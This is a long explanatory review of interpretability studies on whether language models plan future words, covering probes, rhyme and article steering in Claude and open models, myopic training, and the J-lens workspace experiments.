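Dong and colleagues also applied their probes partway through the replies. The probes' accuracy in predicting the story's animal and whether an answer would be correct started high, fell in the middle and rose again near the end. They suggest that models begin with an overview, then concentrate on the next few words, and then return to the overall plan. But they had trained these probes on states from the prompt, so the dip might only mean that the model had begun to store the information in a different form.

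### Predictable without a plan

Hanna and Ameisen object that Dong and colleagues treat successful prediction as if it were planning. A model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 is also easy to predict, but only because its output follows a simple pattern.

The prompt in Dong's experiments plays a similar role to the pattern. The researchers always took the model's most probable next token, so each prompt had only one possible reply. The network computes its internal state from the prompt, so the state can't contain more information about the reply than the prompt does. A successful probe shows that this information is easy to read from the state, but it may have been just as easy to read from the text of the prompt.

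Suppose half the story prompts mention a forest and half mention the sea, and the model writes about a fox in 90% of the forest stories and a whale in 90% of the sea stories. A probe that detects only the setting can predict the animal 90% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The model may not choose an animal until it reaches the noun, so the 40-point difference doesn't show that it planned ahead.

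The real tasks allow similar shortcuts. A request for an essay usually gets a longer reply than a request for the name of a capital city. A maths teacher can estimate how many steps a problem needs without solving it, and someone who has marked medical exams can guess which questions a model will get wrong.

A text-only baseline, which makes predictions from the prompt without access to the model's states, is a better comparison than random guessing. In the forest example, this baseline would also score 90%, so a probe would have to do better to provide any evidence about the model. Even then, the extra information might not be a plan. For example, the model's states could contain a good estimate of a problem's difficulty, which a simple text classifier would miss, before the model has settled anything about its solution.

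### Choosing a path through a graph

Early information about later steps is harder to explain away when the task requires that information. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to find paths between numbered points. The prompt lists the links between points, and the network writes a path from point 1 to point 2.

Suppose the links are 1–5, 5–8, 8–2, 1–7, 7–6 and 6–3. Point 1 links to both 5 and 7, but only 5 leads to the goal. To choose its first step for a good reason, the network has to use information about later steps, much as a model has to use information about the noun to write "an" for a good reason.

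Instead of probes, the researchers used mutual information, which measures how much one thing reduces uncertainty about another. They trained a second network to sort the model's internal states into a limited number of types. They then counted how often each type of prompt state, a, occurred with each type of later state, b:

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) × log₂ [p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))]

If A and B each have two equally likely types and always match, their mutual information is 1 bit. It falls to 0.53 bits if they match 90% of the time, and to zero if they match half the time.

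The researchers compared the prompt states with the state just before each later token. In networks trained on an artificial grammar, the mutual information fell to about a fifth of its initial value after ten tokens of output, but in the path-finding networks it stayed high. On short paths, the prompt states shared more information with the state just before the second point after the start than with the state just before the first. The network may have worked backwards from the goal, or the second point may just be easier to predict from the prompt because it links directly to the goal.

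Next, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues tested whether the networks represent several possible continuations at once. Each puzzle had two correct paths and a decoy that shared no points with either. For the puzzles that a network solved, the researchers measured how much information its prompt states shared with the correct path it had not used, then divided this by the information shared with the decoy. A ratio above 1 means that the states contained more information about the unused correct path than about the decoy.

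| Training | Short paths: ratio | Short paths: solved | Long paths: ratio | Long paths: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 7.60 | 92% | 1.45 | 60% |
| Several tokens at once | 6.29 | 88% | 1.82 | 85% |

The result for short paths is fairly good evidence that the networks work out more than the path they write. An unused path never appears in the output, so a state that represented only the coming words would not favour that path over the decoy. But a network could get a ratio above 1 by marking every point near the goal, without tracing either path in full.

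The evidence for long paths is weaker. If all three paths leave from the start, a network that picked one at random and followed it would succeed two thirds of the time, and the network with ordinary training succeeded only 60% of the time.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues do not treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning. They also trained each of these networks on a single task, so, as with Othello-GPT, the results may not apply to a chatbot. In a network they trained on web pages, the choice of the next token depended mostly on the most recent words.

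### When early predictions stop working

A probe can also detect a plan that the model later abandons. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, argue that this happens regularly, and they explain it with Bayes' rule:

P(reply | prompt) ∝ P(prompt | reply) × P(reply)

On this account, a prompt written by a person differs from text the model would write itself, so the model is uncertain about which replies fit it, and its general habits have more influence on its first plan. As the model writes, more of the context is its own text, so this uncertainty falls and the plan shifts. Early states would then predict later words badly even if the model had a plan at every moment.

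To test this, the researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to guess the heights of 60 random British adults, one after another. They repeated this with 69 different starting heights and used regression to predict later guesses from earlier internal states. The regression fitted much less well for guesses further ahead. But for predictions three guesses ahead, the fit improved as the list grew. R², the share of variation that the regression accounts for, rose to nearly 0.8 for Llama and close to 1.0 for Qwen.

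Yan and colleagues interpret the rise as a plan becoming stable. A simpler explanation may be that the lists became repetitive. The models always wrote their most probable next token, which often leads to loops, and once a list repeats 170, 165, 180, the third number ahead is easy to predict. A baseline that used only the numbers already written would help distinguish the two explanations. The regression for each position also had just 69 sequences to fit and more than 3,500 input values from each internal state, so a high R² needs confirmation on new sequences.

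In a second experiment, the models saw 64 numbers drawn from a bell curve and had to continue the list. When the true average was 10, Llama's first number averaged −1.9 over 100 attempts. When the researchers replaced the 64 numbers with ones Llama had written, its next number averaged 9.4. This fits the theory that models handle their own text better, but Qwen showed no significant difference at any of the seven averages tested. The experiment measured only what the models wrote, so it can't show that an internal plan had changed.

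Yan and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary prose may not follow the same pattern. If it does, a probe's reading at the end of the prompt would capture only an early version of the plan, and researchers would need to probe the model throughout the reply.

### Prepared for later or useful now

An early state can help a model write later words even if the network didn't prepare it for them. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) describes two explanations for such help. In pre-caching, the network computes something because it will probably help with later words, even though it doesn't help with the next one. In the breadcrumbs explanation, the network computes only what helps with the next word, and this turns out to be useful later as well. For example, representing a story as being about a hospital helps the network predict both the next word and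 words a paragraph later.

Pre-caching is possible because of how training works. When a network predicts a word badly, training adjusts the computation at that position and also the computation at earlier positions that fed into it. Let L_j be the error on word j and θ_i the weights as the network uses them at position i. Ordinary training adjusts the computation at position i using

∂L_i/∂θ_i + ∂L_(i+1)/∂θ_i + … + ∂L_n/∂θ_i

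Every term after the first rewards the network for helping with later words. Wu and colleagues removed those terms, a method they call myopic training. A myopic network can still read its earlier states, but it wasn't trained to make them useful for later words. If it predicts text as well as an ordinary network, breadcrumbs are enough to explain the ordinary network's performance. If it does worse, the difference measures the benefit of pre-caching.

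The first experiment used a task that requires preparation. At each position the network receives a random number x. Usually it only has to repeat x, but sometimes it must add up the values of sin(10x) for the previous ten numbers. A small two-layer network can't compute all of that at once, so it helps to work out each sine when its number arrives. When 30% of positions required the sum, the ordinary network's error was 0.003 and the myopic network's was 1.03. Always answering zero would give an error of 1.26. Probes found each sine in the ordinary network at the position where its number arrived, even when only 1% of positions required the sum and any given sine had a 90% chance of never being needed.

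Wu and colleagues got a very different result with ordinary text, when they trained networks with the design of the smallest GPT-2 on 64-token passages. The last column below converts the error into the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a reader just as uncertain.

| Network | Error | Equally likely tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 | 27 |
| Myopic | 3.40 | 30 |
| Cannot read earlier positions | 5.33 | 206 |

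The myopic network got 94% of the benefit of reading earlier positions, so breadcrumbs account for nearly all of that benefit at this size. In another test, the researchers fed a new network the ordinary network's earlier states and trained it to predict only the present word. Its error was 3.26, barely lower than the ordinary network's 3.28, which suggests that the ordinary network loses very little accuracy on the present word by preparing for later ones.

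Pre-caching became more important in larger models, up to the 2.8 billion parameters that Wu and colleagues tested. Current models are far larger, so the GPT-2 result is weak evidence about them. Some recent models do better when given meaningless filler, such as a count from 1 to 100. This hints that they pre-cache, because working on a sum during the count doesn't help them predict the next number in it. Wu and colleagues found evidence for a link between filler gains and pre-caching in a smaller experiment on multiplication.

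However, pre-caching is different from planning. The network that stored sines prepared them for later use without choosing anything it would write. Conversely, a model that represents "accountant" in order to choose between "a" and "an" is planning by Hanna and Ameisen's definition, but myopic training would also reward this because the noun helps the model predict the very next word. Some of a language model's useful states could therefore be plans even if all of them were breadcrumbs.

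### Better controls for probes

A probe can mislead by computing a value itself instead of reading it from the network. Wu and colleagues chose sin(10x) partly because it has almost no linear relationship with x, so a linear probe can find it only if the network has already computed it. They also cite John Hewitt and Percy Liang's argument that a probe's score may mean little without a reasonable baseline.

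One such baseline uses scrambled labels. Researchers keep the internal states but assign the reply lengths to the wrong prompts, then train the probe again. If the probe still beats chance on the test prompts, the experiment has a fault. For example, the researchers may have accidentally trained the probe on some of the test prompts and their labels. In a stricter version, researchers give each word or topic a fixed, arbitrary label. The network has no reason to represent these labels, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised them. The researchers can see how much better the probe does on the real labels.

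Scrambling does not solve the problem of the forest and the sea, because it breaks the link between the setting and the animal as well as any link between a plan and the animal. Comparison with a second model could help. If the second model's states predict the first model's replies as well as the first model's own states do, the probe is probably detecting something about the prompt that both models represent. This test is most useful on prompts to which the two models reply differently.

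Researchers can also keep the prompt the same and let the model choose its words partly at random. If half of its stories are about a fox and half about a rabbit, the model can't have settled on the animal by the end of the prompt, because its state there is the same every time. If a probe could separate the fox stories from the rabbit stories several sentences before either animal appears, and a text-only baseline could not yet do so from the words so far, that would be much better evidence that the model had chosen early. Dong and colleagues suggest a related improvement, training probes to predict the range of replies a prompt can produce, but they left it for later work.

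A probe that passed all these tests would still not show that the model uses the information the probe reads. The model's internal states might encode "fox" from the second sentence onwards, but the model might still work out the animal again from the earlier text when it reaches the noun. Two of the three models in Ma and Rui's study of couplets seem to have done something like this with rhymes.

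## Changing a planned word to see whether the text changes

Researchers can test whether a model uses an early representation of a future word by removing or replacing that representation and seeing what the model writes. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

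### The rabbit at the end of the line

Claude followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found representations of "rabbit" and another possible ending, "habit", at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line.

When researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude tended to write "His hunger was a powerful habit". The words before the ending changed too, since the original "like a starving" would lead awkwardly to "habit". The researchers could also make Claude end the line with "green", which doesn't rhyme with "grab it". These interventions worked only when made at the line break, before Claude began the line. Adding "green" just before the end of the line had no effect, although it should have worked at least as well there if it simply pushed Claude towards saying the word.

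They then added "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and Claude ended its line with the added word 70% of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, it had originally written "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" added it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". (Anthropic did something similar in 2026, when it changed a planned "coming fight" to "morning light".)

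A line that follows "light" would hardly ever end in "green" by chance, so the state at the line break can control the ending. But adding a word shows only what Claude does with a plan that researchers supply. Lindsey and colleagues found words that Claude had planned by itself in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, either Claude had not planned an ending or their method did not detect the plan.

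### A more readable copy of the network

A single neuron in a language model often responds to many unrelated things. To deal with this, the researchers trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's multilayer perceptrons using 30 million artificial neurons called features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to one recognisable thing. The "green" feature, for instance, is active on the word "green" in many kinds of text, even when it is misspelled.

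The analysis of a prompt then has four steps:

1. Run the prompt and record which features are active at each token.
2. Calculate how much each feature raises or lowers the others and the final word. The resulting diagram is an attribution graph.
3. Remove the weak connections and group features with similar meanings by hand.
4. Return to the original model, strengthen or weaken one of these groups, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

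For the carrot couplet, the graph showed that "it" at the end of the first line activated features for the rhyming sound, which activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break. A second graph, for the word "like" in the second line, showed that the "rabbit" features had strengthened features that are usually active just before a comparison. The planned ending had therefore helped to select a word several words earlier.

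The second network imitates the original's perceptrons but not its attention, so the researchers take the attention patterns from the original run as given. A graph can therefore show that information about the rhyme moved to the line break, but not why Claude attended to "it" from there. The imitation is also imperfect, so the graph has to include error terms that nobody can interpret.

The fourth step matters most because it tests Claude itself rather than the imitation. Some of the changes inside the network follow automatically from how the researchers intervene, so Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the text Claude writes.

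Anthropic's researchers estimate that their attribution graphs gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. So the carrot couplet shows that Claude can plan a rhyme, but not how often it does. Outside researchers can't repeat the experiment on Claude because Anthropic hasn't released its weights, so they have used open models instead.

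### Planning forwards and backwards

Hanna and Ameisen use a definition of latent planning that was inspired by the rhyme result and has two parts, forward and backward planning. In forward planning, the model's representation of a word beyond the next token causes it to write that word later, as happened with "rabbit" at the end of the line. In backward planning, the representation also affects the words leading up to the planned word, as "rabbit" did with "like". A model could plan forwards without planning backwards. For example, it might represent "rabbit" at the line break, write six words that the representation didn't affect, and then write "rabbit" whether or not it made sense.

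Hanna and Ameisen used this definition to test Dong and colleagues' claim that a model's state at the end of a prompt reveals which animal it will put in a story. They gave models the opening sentence of a story and asked for a second sentence that introduced an animal. Their probe predicted the animal fairly well in some models, including Llama-3-8B. They then replaced the state at the last token of the prompt, in every layer, with the state from a prompt that had produced a different animal.

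The model switched to the other prompt's animal less than 10% of the time, and usually the animal didn't change. The model could have worked out the animal again from the rest of the prompt, but the result suggests that the state the probe was reading did not determine the choice.

These stories also showed little sign of backward planning. In one, "a small, curious fox darted into the garage", but many animals are small and curious, so those words don't suggest that the model was preparing to mention a fox in particular.

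### Why the model writes "an"

To test the definition on a simpler task, Hanna and Ameisen wrote 458 descriptions like "Someone who handles financial records is". They gave each description to open models from the Qwen-3 family, along with one completed example so that the models would continue with an article and a noun.

The right article was "a" for 353 of the descriptions, so a model that always wrote "a" would have been right 77% of the time. The two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, did this. The 4 and 8 billion parameter models got some of the "an" cases right, and the 14 billion parameter model got more than 80% of them right.

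The smaller models may have worked out what came next despite their mistakes. In a similar task, models read that there were 5 dogs but 4 went away, and had to continue from "Now there". Small models correctly worked out that one dog remained but wrote "there are 1 dog".

In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for accounting and "accountant" were already active at the word "is". These features strengthened others that promote the word "accountant", which in turn strengthened features that promote "an". When the researchers switched off the features for the planned noun, "an" became less likely. When they made these features five times stronger in cases where a model had got the article wrong, "an" became much more likely. This also worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, which had far fewer such features active when they got the article wrong than when they got it right. Boosting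 randomly chosen features didn't help.

Neither change made much difference when the right article was "a". This fits the idea that the model writes "a" by default and needs information about the noun mainly when it has to write something else.

Hanna and Ameisen also tested whether the "accountant" features raise the score of "an" directly. They changed the noun features again but held all other features fixed. The effects were much weaker, and boosting the noun features now lowered the probability of the right article as often as it raised it. So most of the influence must pass through other features, such as the ones that promote "an".

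The model might instead treat "an accountant" as one long word, which would require no planning. This is much less plausible for "there is 1 dog", where the choice between "is" and "are" depends on the result of a subtraction. The researchers found similar planning features in that task.

The model might also choose the article first and then a noun to fit it. To test this, the researchers supplied the wrong article. The best models still wrote the expected noun 30% to 40% of the time, so the noun doesn't depend entirely on the article.

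The word "financial" might instead activate the general subject of accounting, which could make "an" and "accountant" more likely independently of each other. Some of the features that Hanna and Ameisen changed may well represent the subject rather than the noun. Researchers could test this by replacing the planned word "accountant" with "bookkeeper", which belongs to the same subject but needs "a". If the article changed too, the subject alone couldn't explain it.

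### Rhymes without much preparation

Hanna and Ameisen then gave the Qwen-3 models 985 opening lines of couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time, or about 80% if we count pairs such as "craze" and "page" that share only a vowel sound.

The model usually rhymed without choosing an ending in advance. Near the end of the second line, features that detect the approaching end of a line of verse became active and caused the model to retrieve the rhyming sound from the end of the first line. When the researchers strengthened these features near the start of the line, the models rhymed more than two words too early. Sometimes they kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

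To test for forward planning, the researchers weakened the features for the rhyming sound at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a different sound. The larger models then used the new rhyme about 40% of the time. The middle of the second line often changed too.

To test for backward planning, Hanna and Ameisen checked whether the new words in the middle of a steered line prepared for the new rhyme. They took lines that a model had written with and without steering, removed the last word from each, and had the model finish them while they steered it towards the new rhyme. It produced that rhyme about equally often in both cases, so the new words had not made the rhyme easier to reach. They conclude that even their 14-billion-parameter model seldom plans several tokens ahead, apart from occasional short phrases like "in the night".

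They suggest that pretraining gives models little reason to learn to plan, because the next token always comes from the original text, whatever the network predicted. A network that predicts "a" before "accountant" is penalized for that one token, but it is then given "an" and never has to continue from its own mistake. Reinforcement learning, in which a model continues from its own words, might encourage more planning. If so, results from these models could understate how much newer ones plan.

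### Steering rhymes in 23 open models

*What's the plan?* reports more widespread planning, in 23 models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. The researchers used a much simpler method, which needs no transcoder. They collected 105 opening lines for each of ten rhyming sounds and averaged a model's internal states over most of the lines for each sound. To change a rhyme from "-ick" to "-ain", for example, they added this difference to the state at one token:

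1.5 × (average state for "-ain" lines − average state for "-ick" lines)

When researchers steered the models towards a new rhyme at the last word of the first line, most models produced that rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed. For instance, without steering, Gemma2 9B followed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

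The researchers also tested whether the words in the middle of a line led up to its rhyme. For example, a model had followed a line about "reddish brick" with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". They removed the first line and the word "trick", then had the model complete the second line. If the middle words had led up to the rhyme, the model should choose an "-ick" word more often than it would after lines written for other rhymes. All 23 models passed this kind of test.

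Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as reliably as ordinary lines led to the original one. Because the first line stayed the same, any tendency of its subject, bricks, to favour certain endings can't easily explain this.

The same researchers tested the choice between "a" and "an", using questions with answers such as "an eye" or "a heart". In all 23 models, steering at the question mark towards a noun that needed the other article changed how often the model wrote "a" and "an". The steering direction came from whole questions, so it may have changed what the question seemed to be about as well as the planned answer.

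In Gemma2 9B, the rhyme information travelled mainly through two attention heads, parts of an attention layer that each gather their own kind of information. Copying just these heads' outputs from a steered run produced 59% to 93% of the steering effect in four couplets. The heads contributed little when the model answered questions, so this model seems to use separate mechanisms to plan rhymes and answers.

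### The last word or the line break

Steering at the last word of a line can't show much about planning by itself. Changing the internal state at "fright" to resemble the state at "fear" is almost the same as editing the prompt. Any model that can rhyme will then tend to end the next line with a word that rhymes with "fear", even if it chooses that word only when it gets there. The result is therefore about equally likely with or without a plan.

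A change at the line break is more informative because no rhyming word appears there. The change can redirect the rhyme only if the model has moved information about the rhyme to that position and later uses it from there.

Ma and Rui, in a workshop paper, compared the two positions in 14 models. They patched in states from a line with a different ending and counted how often the model switched to the new rhyme. After "She felt a sudden sense of fright, and hoped that", for example, a model with states from the "fear" version continued "someone would appear". These are the results for two models from each family when they patched every layer at once:

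| Model | New rhyme after patching the last word | New rhyme after patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 42% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3-8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

In Gemma-3-27B, which has 62 layers, the influence moved from the last word to the line break at around layer 30. Five attention heads transferred nearly all of it. When Ma and Rui patched only the information that these heads carried from the last word to the line break, the model switched rhymes 57% of the time, compared with 63% when they replaced the whole state in the most effective layer. Patching random sets of heads had no effect.

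Each percentage comes from only five pairs of prompts, with 20 attempts per pair. For Gemma-3-27B, the rate in that layer ranged from 40% to 90% across the pairs. But Ma and Rui got the same pattern when they steered the model using many more lines. *What's the plan?* had also found a pronounced effect at the line break in Gemma-3-27B, as well as in Gemma-2-9B, which Ma and Rui did not test. The Llama model is more than twice as large as Gemma-3-27B but showed almost no effect at the line break, so size can't be the whole explanation.

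Probes could also read the rhyme at the line break in the largest Qwen and Llama models. Ma and Rui suggest that attention might simply copy it there from the earlier rhyming word, without any later step using the copy.

### Planning in a few lines of code

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) propose another pair of conditions in the preprint *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. The first, future-token encoding, is that a feature promotes a token the model will write later. The second, precursor influence, is that weakening the feature changes the next token and at least one of the tokens in between, and stops the later token from appearing.

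They gave Gemma-2-2B the couplet that Lindsey and colleagues had given Claude. Gemma wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but none of its features met both conditions. The features that promote "habit" affected the text only immediately before that word, so the model seems to have improvised a good rhyme.

The same model did appear to plan in some short Python programs. In one task, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second item, which Python calls item 1 because it counts from 0. Before the model wrote the comma that introduces the sorting rule, a feature that makes "1" a more likely output was already active. When the researchers weakened this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program no longer sorted the list correctly.

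In another task, the model had to arrange digits to make the largest possible number. It normally began by sorting them. When the researchers weakened a feature that promotes "sort", the model started with a variable called "max_num" and never sorted the digits. At other points in these programs, the model showed no sign of planning.

Weakening a feature can also damage the program in unrelated ways, and the later token might disappear for that reason. Nainani and colleagues excluded nonsensical outputs, but a program can be wrong and still make sense. Replacing the planned token would be a better test. If they changed "1" to "0" and the model wrote a working program that sorted by the first item, damage to the network would be a poor explanation for the change.

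### Planning that other methods might miss

*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026), a single-author preprint, reports that planning was "invisible" to six common methods, including steering and patching. In Gemma 2 2B, none of them could redirect a rhyme, but changing the features of a cross-layer transcoder could.

In the main example, the model had to finish a line that began "And found a hidden passage" with a rhyme for "about". Jacopin suppressed features for words that rhyme with "about" and strengthened one for "around". This raised the probability of "around" from about one in 20 million to 46%, but only at the last token before the model wrote the rhyming word. A smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B, showed a similar pattern.

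No words come between that token and the rhyme, so the experiment tests how the model chooses its next word. It doesn't meet Hanna and Ameisen's condition for forward planning, and backward planning can't occur there. In a note added in July 2026, Jacopin reports that the same change has no effect at the line break in either model and limits the claim about transcoders to the six methods tested.

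The other methods may also have failed because of where Jacopin used them. Steering and patching did not work at the end of the prompt, but Ma and Rui changed the rhyme 59% of the time in a 1-billion-parameter Llama-3 model by patching the last word of the first line. Researchers therefore don't always need a transcoder to change a rhyme, although transcoders can help them identify the particular planned word.

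### Where the studies really disagree

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the difference between a rhyming sound and a rhyming word. A model can get the sound of "fright" by looking back at the word in the text, which gives it some information about how the next line will end even if it has not chosen an ending. Claude's "rabbit" did not appear anywhere in the prompt, so Claude had already narrowed the possible endings to particular words.

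Most of the open models seem to take the rhyming sound directly from the end of the first line. Gemma-3-27B moves it to the line break, but the experiments don't show whether it also picks a word there. Gemma-2-2B wrote "crunchy habit" without any detectable plan, which agrees with Jacopin's finding that the line break has no effect in that family's 2-billion-parameter model.

The results on articles are also compatible. Hanna and Ameisen found that only their largest model reliably wrote "an" without steering, while *What's the plan?* found that steering could change the articles of much smaller models. A small model may connect nouns to articles too weakly to overcome its tendency to write "a", but still change the article when researchers boost that connection. Hanna and Ameisen found this pattern in their 4- and 8-billion-parameter models.

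The disagreement about backward planning in couplets is harder to resolve. *What's the plan?* found it in every model, but Hanna and Ameisen found very little, and the two tests are not equally sensitive to small effects. Suppose the middle of a line, shown to the model alone, raises the chance of an "-ick" ending from 5% to 15%. *What's the plan?* removes the first line, so its test would detect the increase. Hanna and Ameisen keep the first line and continue to steer the model, so it might produce the rhyme 40% of the time whatever the middle words are. The middle words could therefore slightly favour the rhyme in most models without the line being built around its ending.

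Researchers could settle this by running both tests on the same couplets and models. They would also need to include newer models, because Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from 2024 and the largest open model in these studies has 70 billion parameters. The existing results may be weak evidence of how the most capable current models write.

### Is an early rhyme a thought?

TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* said the rabbit result contradicts the view that language models are just sophisticated autocomplete. The result is strong evidence against the idea that a model has no goal beyond the next token, because Claude changed its earlier words to reach a planned ending.

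A planned rhyme is much weaker evidence that Claude represents what its words are about, because the plan is for a word, and rhyme depends on how words sound. A model could choose "rabbit" because it rhymes, then write "like a starving" because such phrases often come before animal names. It would be using statistics about words to work backwards from an ending as well as forwards from a beginning.

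People also have to choose a noun before they can say "an", and we would normally call that choice part of speaking, not part of deciding what to say. If "thought before language" means having something to say before choosing the words, neither the article nor the rhyme is a very good test of it.

There are hints that the planned item carries some meaning as well as a sound. One line that Lindsey and colleagues print from their "rabbit" experiments ends in "a timid hare". This would be odd if the feature represented only the spelling or sound of "rabbit", but it's only one line. When Hanna and Ameisen tested the choice between the Spanish articles "el" and "la", the features they found for the coming noun responded to the English word. But changing these features had little effect on the article, so they are not good evidence of planning in Spanish.

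Lindsey and colleagues have stronger evidence from tasks without rhyme. They asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, then replaced the features for smallness with features for heat taken from an English prompt. Claude gave the opposite of "hot" in each language. This suggests that Claude represents at least some meanings in a form that several languages share.

The researchers also asked Claude to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". It answered "Austin", and features for Texas were active on the way to that answer. When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, Claude answered "Sacramento". The network also had a shortcut from Dallas to Austin, so Claude didn't rely only on the intermediate step. But it never wrote "Texas" and didn't need to, so "Texas" was an intermediate conclusion, not a word it planned to say. The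 reasoning is very simple, but it is closer to what most people mean by thinking before speaking than choosing a rhyme early is.

A better test would use a plan that fixes the content of a longer text but leaves the wording open. Suppose a model is writing a detective story and already represents the butler as the murderer. Researchers could change that representation to the gardener before the model writes any clues. If the clues were then muddy boots and missing shears instead of a stained silver tray, and the same thing happened when the model wrote in French, it would be hard to describe the plan as just a word that the model would write later.

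## Removing reasoning while leaving fluent language intact

Researchers who changed Claude's planned rhyme showed that one representation had shaped one line of verse, but not whether the process that forms plans and draws inferences is separate from the one that keeps sentences grammatical. To test whether they are separate, researchers look for a dissociation, in which removing part of a system destroys one ability and spares another. The brain-damaged patients who had lost their grammar but could still find number rules showed such a dissociation.

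Removing a model's reasoning while leaving its prose fluent can be stronger evidence than decoding a plan. A probe may be able to predict a model's next ten words from its internal states even if the model has no plan. But if the surface hypothesis is right, and the model gets its inferences and its prose from the same statistics over word forms, an ablation that ruins the inferences should ruin the prose too.

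An ablation can also harm reasoning more than language simply because reasoning takes more steps. Suppose the ablation only adds noise, so that each step of any task fails 20% of the time. A one-step task would still succeed 80% of the time, but a five-step task only 33% (0.8^5). The model would seem to have lost its reasoning, although the damage wasn't specific to reasoning. Researchers can check for this by doing the same amount of damage elsewhere in the network. They can also look for an ablation that harms language more than reasoning.

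### Finding the words a model is ready to say

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic reported a dissociation in Claude. They first looked for internal states that a model could put into words, whether or not it was about to do so.

Their method is called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Imagine changing the internal state at one layer and token position by a tiny amount, then measuring how the last layer's states change at that position and every later one. A Jacobian is a table of such effects. The researchers averaged these tables over a thousand passages of text:

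J_ℓ = average of ∂h_(final, t′) / ∂h_(ℓ, t), over all passages and all positions t′ ≥ t

Here h_(ℓ, t) is the state at layer ℓ and position t, and h_(final, t′) is the last layer's state at the same position or a later one. To read a state, they multiply it by J_ℓ and treat the result as if it had come from the last layer:

word probabilities = softmax(W_U × norm(J_ℓ × h_ℓ))

W_U is the table the model uses to turn its last state into a score for every token. "Norm" rescales the numbers, and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that the state makes the model more likely to produce, now or later.

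The averaging removes effects that depend on a particular passage. Suppose a direction raises the score of "spider" by 2, 3 and 1 in three passages, and changes the score of "web" by 4, −3 and −1. The averages are 2 and 0, so the lens connects this direction with "spider" but not with "web".

Each token in the vocabulary gets its own direction. There are more tokens than dimensions in a state, so adding up enough of these directions could produce any state. The researchers therefore allow only a few directions at a time, usually no more than 25, and only in positive amounts. The J-space is the set of states that such sums can produce. The J-space part of a typical state accounts for less than 10% of its variance, so most of what the network computes lies outside the J-space.

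The lens produces mostly noise in about the first third of the layers and shows the next token in the last few. The experiments focus on the layers in between.

Earlier researchers had already found some of this with the logit lens, a simpler method that applies W_U directly to a middle layer's state, with no Jacobian. Gurnee and colleagues credit them with using it to read the unspoken middle step of a two-step question, and then changing that step to redirect the answer. Gurnee and colleagues also find that the logit lens recovers much of the same content as the J-lens, though less reliably and mostly in later layers. On two-step questions, removing a J-lens direction disturbed the model's output about twice as much as removing the corresponding logit-lens direction.

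### Swapping a spider for an ant

One of the prompts was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". To answer "8", a model presumably has to think of a spider, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The lens showed "spider" in Claude's middle layers. The researchers measured how strongly the state pointed towards "spider" and towards "ant". When they swapped the two amounts and left the rest of the state unchanged, Claude answered "6".

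They repeated this with 50 two-hop prompts, which require one unstated fact to reach another, and picked the replacement at random from the same category. The answer changed to match the replacement in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models they tested, and in 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. A disturbance unrelated to the unstated fact would hardly ever produce the specific wrong answer that matches the replacement.

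The researchers also tested whether swapping in the direction for "ant" worked only because that direction already contains a little of "6". They swapped the answers directly and compared the layers at which the two kinds of swap worked. Swapping the intermediate took effect about 17% earlier in the network. If it had worked only by bringing in the answer, both swaps should have worked at the same depth.

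Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the insides of language models, reviewed the study at Anthropic's request. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), he considers a subtler explanation, using the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". A model might have a general direction for Frenchness and another for capital cities, and add them to get "Paris". It would then answer in one step without first concluding "France". In that case, swapping the country and swapping the capital should work about equally well in the same layers.

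Nanda thinks the difference in depth makes this unlikely for Claude. But when he repeated the experiment on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, the two swaps worked about equally well on some prompts. So some questions that look like two steps to us may be one step for a model.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the state. They made a probe for each intermediate without using the lens, by averaging the model's states over several prompts that implied it in different ways. Then they split each probe into its J-space part, which carried roughly 10–15% of the variance, and the remainder. Over 90 prompts, swapping only the J-space part changed the answer 61% of the time. Swapping the remainder changed it 28% of the time, but only 6% when they held the J-space part at its original value. Most of the remainder's effect had apparently passed through the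 J-space in a later layer.

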